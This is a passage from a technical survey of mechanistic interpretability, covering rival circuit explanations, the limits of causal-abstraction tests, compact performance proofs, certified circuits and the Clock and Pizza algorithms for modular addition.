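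One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. In an XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly. Each had on average about 536 interpretations that assigned a logical operation to every neuron and fitted the neurons' activations, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as distributed alignment search does. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Larger networks had more valid explanations, and a check on a network trained on images of handwritten digits found 3,209 circuits that passed.

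Some of the surplus accounts may be harmless because they describe the same operation in different terms. Suppose a neuron is active unless both inputs are false. If "active" stands for true, the neuron computes "or", while if "active" stands for false, it computes "neither". But XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these have different intermediate steps.

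Explanations also pass easily on XOR because it has only four possible inputs, and so only 16 pairs to swap between, whereas the adding network has a million pairs. Richer tasks should rule out more explanations, though the result for handwritten digits suggests that they won't always rule out enough. A researcher who finds a perfect circuit has grounds to call it a circuit for the behaviour, but would need to search for others before calling it the only one.

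### When the map does the computing

DAS restricts the map to rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The test then can't distinguish between rival algorithms that solve the task. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, as all possible texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

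Suppose, for example, that the adding network computes $x+y$ first, but someone wants to show that it computes $y+z$ first. The activations still identify the whole input, so a complicated enough map can recover all three digits and calculate $y+z$ itself. If the value of $y+z$ for (2, 3, 4) is replaced with its value for (5, 1, 8), the network should answer 2 + 9 = 11. The map only has to return an activation that leads to 11, such as the one for (5, 1, 5). The network then appears to have computed $y+z$, although only the map did.

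Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, non-linear maps on Pythia language models for the Mary and John task, testing an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the task comparing two pairs of objects, non-linear maps reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network.

However, the maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. A map that passes on familiar names and fails on new ones has probably memorised how to produce the right outputs, so it is useful to test maps with untrained networks and fresh data, as with probes.

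### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia experiments, IIA with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored close to 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they may also have been computing part of the answer.

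Restricting the search to linear maps relies on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but no known case of a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. The assumption is therefore plausible, but the restricted search will miss any variable stored non-linearly.

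Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose that a model represents gender as $g$ (1 for "man", −1 for "woman") and verb number as $n$ (positive for singular), and that the two never interact. Both sentences then have $n=1$. Now describe the activation with the coordinates

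$$c=g,\qquad d=n-g,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad n=c+d.$$

"Man" has $c=1$ and $d=0$. Replacing its $c$ with the −1 from "woman" changes $n$ to −1, and the model produces a plural verb. Putting the $c$ from "man" into "woman" gives $n=3$ and a singular verb. The absurd rule passes the test because the chosen coordinates link two directions that the model keeps separate. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and found one for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They regard the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described as a special case.

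They also found one that a researcher might easily believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Mueller and colleagues proposed in their benchmark that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. Rotations failed to find the carry, but slightly more flexible linear maps appeared to find it. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well.

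However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject–verb agreement, a feature the model does use, the two directions could line up. Removing both directions from Llama lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop isn't conclusive by itself because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, later layers may have compensated for the loss. Together with the geometry, it is strong evidence that Llama doesn't normally use this feature to carry, though it might still carry a one in some other way.

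They prove that such matches exist whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output. They also prove a version for plain rotations, under stricter conditions. Restricting the map therefore reduces the number of false matches but doesn't eliminate them. Removing the feature to check whether the model's normal behavior depends on it catches some of the rest.

### Accepting equivalent explanations

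Another reply is that several explanations are acceptable if they amount to the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They developed a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is:

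1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Compare the internal representations of a model with those of its own variant and with those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times. If the model's own variant is the closer match only about half the time, the two models look interchangeable and their "congruity" is near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

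They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting networks. On the name task, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

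If this holds up more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one with the same interpretation. It could also help them sort Méloux and colleagues' thousands of explanations into fewer groups. But high congruity between two models doesn't show which algorithm they share. For the language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on circuits that other researchers had found, so an incomplete circuit could produce variants that no longer work in the same way.

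### Asking only for useful predictions

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, and might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an adding network that never makes a mistake. But suppose the network's first addition fails whenever the result is above 15. A network that starts with $x+y$ would get (9, 8, 1) wrong and (1, 8, 9) right, and one that starts with $y+z$ would do the opposite. Someone who had tested only small digits would have no warning of these errors, because both explanations predict those sums perfectly.

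Joshi and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that success on one task supports a prediction about another only if it rules out explanations that would pass the first and fail the second. They cite edits to models' factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A pragmatist could reasonably advise testing on the inputs people care about when those inputs are available. When they aren't, the remaining rival explanations are a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

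### Assumptions that papers leave out

Every test in this section relies on an assumption it doesn't check. DAS, for example, assumes that a high IIA comes from the network and not from the search. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers stated such assumptions in ten well-known papers, including those on circuits and patching by Wang, Conmy, Makelov and their respective colleagues.

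None of the ten papers had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more did this in part. The two that distinguished the score from the claim were both about how methods fail.

The audit is only suggestive. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a larger check on 30 papers, two people found no dedicated section on assumptions either, but they worked from abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements. A paper can also discuss its assumptions well without giving them a section.

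Their remedy is still worth adopting. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and what kind of evidence supports it. It should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For the adding network, one assumption would be that $L$ doesn't store $x$ and $y$ separately. A researcher could test this by looking for a part of $L$ that changes $x$ alone.

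### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each rung asks a different question, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Applied to a chat model's refusals, the rungs are:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
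| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on this prompt |

Counterfactual claims about a network are hard to establish, even though a researcher can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. The researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed. If later layers compensate for the change, the answer depends on whether the researcher lets them, and "would have refused" has no definite meaning until that is specified. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify it before they make counterfactual claims.

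In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of the verb. A paper might report that a probe can predict a property from a layer and then say that the layer "encodes" it, which many readers will take to mean that the model uses it. The count depends on how the annotators mapped such verbs to rungs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

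For the adding network, "a probe recovers $x+y$ from $L$" is a claim about association. "Swapping $L$ gave the predicted sum on 98% of 10,000 new pairs" is a claim about intervention. "The network answered 9 on (2, 3, 4) because $L$ held 5" is a counterfactual claim, which also requires saying what would have stayed the same if $L$ had held something else.

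## Proving a bound on performance from an explanation

Swapping activations on 10,000 random pairs gives statistical evidence about other pairs like them. A proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\left[\text{score of } M \text{ on } t\right]\ge b,$$

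where $M$ is one particular trained network, $D$ is a stated distribution of inputs and $b$ is a number. They use accuracy as the score and weight all inputs equally, so the theorem is that the network gets at least a share $b$ of all possible inputs right.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program never returns a number above the true accuracy for any network of this design. The second is a record of running that program on the network's weights to produce $b$. The record is much longer than the argument, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. A program that always returns 0 gives a short but useless proof. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes far too long for all but tiny networks. Someone who knows the mechanism can write a program that skips most of that computation.

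### A network that returns the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. On average they get 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible lists right, after training on less than 2.5% of them.

These networks work much like the imagined list network whose head reads mainly from the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by $e^{1.236}\approx 3.4$. On the list (7, 2, 5, 3), the 7 therefore gets about 12 times as much weight as the 5. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The head copies numbers below about 7 less reliably, but this matters only on the roughly 0.01% of lists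 that contain nothing larger.

### How understanding shortens the proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To certify (7, 2, 5, 3), it checks lists such as (7, 2, 2, 3) and (7, 5, 5, 3). This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of 2s and 5s can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the bound only slightly because order has so little effect. It is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

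A sub-cubic proof can't go through all combinations of three numbers. It relies on the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. In the network that the team studied most closely, copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 logits. Copying some other number could typically favour a wrong answer by up to 43, but the head gives that number less weight:

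| Distance below the largest number | Worst effect, relative to the largest number's weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 1.1 |
| 4 | about 0.3 |

A number just below the largest could in principle overturn a lead of 7, but a number three below could not. The program can therefore assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers without checking what each one does. It counts a list as wrong if another number is too close to the largest, which is the case for about 6.9% of lists in this network.

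These are the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | $2^{13}$ |

The last column estimates how many separate values the proof has to check because the explanation doesn't predict them. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the $64^4$ lists. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and certifies an accuracy 25 points lower. This drop occurs because the shorter proof can't rule out as many errors, since the networks themselves are the same.

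The cubic proof saves more computation as the list gets longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certifies 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes.

Random testing estimates overall accuracy better, and the team used it to estimate that these longer-list networks are right about 99.5% of the time. But a sample can miss rare failures. The proof bounds accuracy on separate groups of lists, so it can also give a bound for a user whose lists are mostly of an unusual kind. The proofs still have one gap, because they treat the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact.

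### What a loose bound reveals

When researchers score a circuit's faithfulness, they choose replacement values for the parts outside it. A proof must hold even if those parts take the most harmful values they could, an approach Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If an explanation wrongly treats an important part as irrelevant, the certified accuracy falls.

The team found some evidence that better explanations come with tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends mainly on each number's size. The closer a network's real table was to the simpler one, the tighter the bound tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

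The proofs also revealed a gap in the team's understanding. The team knew that the head copies numbers, but did not understand how its matrices do so well enough to bound the copying step with less compute than multiplying the matrices out in full.

A loose bound can also come from a crude proof. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10. One of the team's tricks avoids much of this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without it, the average sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349, although the explanation of how the head works is the same.

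Brute force gives the tightest bound without any explanation, so a tight bound alone isn't evidence of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore consider both the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof. They recommend using compact proofs to grade any causal explanation, and other researchers have used such proofs to compare explanations of networks that learned group operations.

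### How small errors produce empty bounds

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main structure from each matrix, leaving four that look like noise. In their main network, the product of these leftovers changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one adds about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers have a relatively small effect.

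But multiplying the matrices is the work that a short proof is meant to avoid. The cheaper ways of bounding the product give much larger numbers:

| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and use a careful shortcut for the rest | 5.67 |
| Use the shortcut throughout | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

Moving from the second method to the third lowers the average certified accuracy from 0.675 to 0.316. The last method is useless because its bound of 2,732 is larger than the difference of about 440 between the scores for 0 and 63. The product could get that large only if the errors in each matrix lined up with those in the next. Nothing suggests that they do, but a proof has to rule out that possibility.

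Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up across a network. If so, better interpretability alone won't fix the problem, because these errors contain no further mechanism to discover.

### Average-case estimates

They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. The sum of 100 errors, each +1 or −1, could be as large as 100, but if the signs are independent, its typical size is only about 10.

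Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this style of reasoning heuristic argument. The basic rule, as stated in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is to presume that two expressions are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. If two parts of a network each fail on 1% of inputs, the first estimate is that both fail together on 0.01% of inputs. An argument showing that both fail on lists beginning with 0 would raise that estimate. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, a heuristic estimate can change with each new argument. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal framework for checking such arguments.

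The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a simple case. It estimates the average loss of wide MLPs from their weights, which is substantially more efficient than running them on sample inputs. However, these networks had random weights, for which the assumption that their parts are independent is easiest to defend. Training creates connections between the parts, and an estimate that overlooks an important connection could be badly wrong. This is a serious weakness for someone worried about a rare, deliberate failure.

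### Extending the proofs to MLPs and language models

The largest-of-four networks have no MLPs, which are harder to summarise because they apply a nonlinear function to every neuron. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but had established the connection only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

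$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one value of $\phi$, and so one rectangle under the curve, and the sum of the rectangles estimates the area.

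The proof bounds how far the rectangles can be from the true integral for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. It covers the nonlinear half of ReLU, since the linear half is easy to summarise exactly. In the main network, the certified error is 48–70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3–5%. The bound is loose because the team couldn't efficiently account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. It applies to the MLP's output and doesn't certify the network's accuracy. The neurons' input and output frequencies matched throughout in 100 of the 151 networks the team trained.

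Writing a new proof by hand for every network would be slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the crosscoder's error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\text{new error at layer } l,$$

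where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose every layer can triple an error and adds 0.1 of its own. After ten layers, the bound is about 2,950.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds for the full model were too loose to guarantee anything, but those for single MLP layers were not. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof counts only the strongest. Penalising this overlap during training helped. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the crosscoder's full reconstruction with the penalty, compared with 10% without it.

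Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it describes when someone replaces words with synonyms, rather than a limit on accuracy. Their software bounds the largest error over a whole region of activations instead of a sample. For GPT-2's first layer, the typical bound for the autoencoder was below 1 in every coordinate, about as much as the synonyms themselves can change the residual stream. The bounds were larger for later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so loose bounds are not the only cause.

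Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to keep its worst-case error small cut the certified error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since it changes its predicted next token for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff also verified layers of a billion-parameter Llama model. But they build each region from activations sampled at that layer, without tracking every synonym through earlier layers, so the single-layer guarantees don't yet combine into one for a whole model.

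### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Two methods from 2026 give guarantees about circuits rather than about accuracy. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a circuit search can return a different circuit when a few of the example inputs change. The method runs a search algorithm many times, deleting each example with probability $p$ in each run. It certifies a component as in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, certifies it as out if more than $\tau$ exclude it, and otherwise abstains.

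Their theorem states that, at a chosen level of confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For example, if $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, then $r=5$. If someone substitutes five examples, a run leaves out all five with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so the substitutions can affect at most 41% of runs. A component that appeared in over 95% of runs will still appear in more than half. A fresh analysis could abstain on that component if it no longer reaches 95%, but can't switch it from in to out.

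Anani and colleagues applied this to three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and GPT-2 Small, which range from about 25 million to 124 million parameters. The certified circuits in GPT-2 Small had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this experimental result. An unstable circuit may reflect the examples more than the model. But stability alone doesn't show that a circuit explains the behaviour, because a search that ignored its examples and always returned the same components would be perfectly stable.

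### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove properties of the circuit itself. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. They can certify either or both of these:

- **Input robustness:** with the activations outside the circuit held at stated values, the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the network's for every input in a region around the chosen examples.
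- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the output stays within $\delta$ whatever values the outside activations take, as long as some input in a stated region could produce them.

Patching robustness addresses the complaint that a circuit's score depends on which replacement values the researchers chose. The guarantee still covers only the stated region, and a larger region is harder to verify.

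They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In one of their examples, a network combines six parts with XOR, and its output always equals the input $x_2$. The parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. All four circuits below give the right output on every input:

| Grade of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
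| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

A search that removes one part at a time can stop at parts 1, 2 and 3 even when part 1 alone is enough, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and have to be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove which grade of minimality each of their algorithms reaches. For a network with $n$ parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit can take as few as about $\log n$ checks, while their algorithm for a locally minimal one can take about $n^2$, and each check may require a proof that takes a lot of computation.

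Their experiments used small vision networks that are standard in verification research, not language models. The verified circuits matched the network throughout the certified regions, while circuits chosen by testing samples stopped matching it after tiny changes to the input. A verified circuit may not be the only one that works, as the four in the table show.

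## Combining techniques and grading the confidence they earn

Even a circuit that comes with a proof may be one of several that work, so researchers usually need more than one kind of evidence for a claim about a mechanism. One of the most thorough examples is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes the method a small transformer learned for adding modulo 113 and checks that description in four ways.

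Addition modulo 113 starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign and predicts the sum. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but got the rest wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

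### Adding numbers by adding angles

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, as addition modulo 113 requires. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, going from one number to the next means turning by $w_k=2\pi k/113$, or $k$ steps of 1/113 of a turn. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the algorithm runs as follows:

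1. The embedding turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of its angle, $\alpha=w_k a$, and does the same for $b$, whose angle is $\beta=w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. Each possible answer $c$ has an angle too, $\gamma=w_k c$. The output weights compute how closely it matches the summed angle:

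$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)=\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma+\sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies to get the logit for $c$.

Step 3 needs no further multiplication of activations, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants that the network can store in its weights.

The total is highest at the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle $\alpha+\beta-\gamma=w_k(a+b-c)$ is a whole number of turns only when $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, $a+b-c$ must then be a multiple of 113, which makes $c$ the correct sum.

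A single frequency is therefore enough in principle, but it gives the right answer only a tiny lead. With $k=14$, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 8 × 14 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4, and the best wrong answer would score about 2.6. The lead would grow from 0.0015 to 2.4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a high-frequency circle has sharp peaks, but several of them. Combining the circles increases the lead because their peaks all line up only at the right answer.

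### Four kinds of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic structure. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. A memorised table of answers would be unlikely to produce these patterns. However, any procedure that places numbers on circles would produce similar ones, so the patterns don't show what the network does with the circles.

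Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a table of how much each neuron affects each logit. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size. The team then measured the neurons' activations along the direction corresponding to each pattern, and the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93–98% of the variance in each case. The MLP has therefore combined the two inputs before the output weights are applied, as step 2 requires.

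The team also fitted formulas to individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Neurons fitted to a given frequency, such as 14, affected the logits almost entirely through that frequency. This counts against the idea that every neuron mixes all the frequencies, but 79 neurons still lack a good formula.

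Finally, the team changed the network to check that it depends on these patterns:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The network therefore uses the periodic patterns.

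The explanation also helped make sense of training. The team measured how well the partly trained network performed with only the five frequencies and without them. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while test performance stayed poor. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the test score would have thought the network learned the method at that point.

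These four kinds of evidence aren't fully independent, because they all describe the network in terms of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how that choice can mislead. Researchers had found a jumble of frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, but they had used the version of the Fourier transform that suits addition. The version that suits multiplication leaves only a few. These networks write each number as a power of a common base and add the exponents.

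### The same circles, a different procedure

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm above the Clock. They also trained a version whose attention always gave every position the same weight. That network also placed its numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

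The Clock needs to multiply activations from one input by activations from the other, and attention can help with this. The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\cdot\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}.$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the last factor is negative. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity, and the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ doubles the half angle. The logits come out as

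$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor causes trouble when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

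Because the formulas differ, the procedures make different predictions:

| Test | Clock | Pizza | Normal attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings (1 = identically) | Differently | Identically | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| How much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to all pairs | A lot | Little | 0.85 | 0.17 |

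On each circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance. (The average of $|\cos|$ is $2/\pi$ and the average of $\cos^2$ is 1/2, which gives $8/\pi^2$.) Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might therefore have mistaken 75% for evidence of a Clock. Nanda and colleagues' formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits, and the gap between 95% and 81% is good evidence that their network isn't a pure Pizza network. They didn't know of the Pizza formula, though, so they had no reason to make the comparison.

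Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two versions. Networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract description that covers these differences. For now, it is risky to assume that another network uses the Clock, even though there is good evidence that one network does.

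### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

A more awkward disagreement arose over networks that combine shuffles, or permutations. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs. This task and modular addition both belong to a large family of operations studied in group theory.

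Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for the whole family. It assigns each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes the shuffle $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is correct. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

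Chughtai and colleagues used much the same four kinds of evidence as Nanda and colleagues. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits and accounted for nearly all of the embedding and unembedding weights. The researchers also recovered the product matrix from the neurons' activations, and found that removing the parts their algorithm required destroyed performance.

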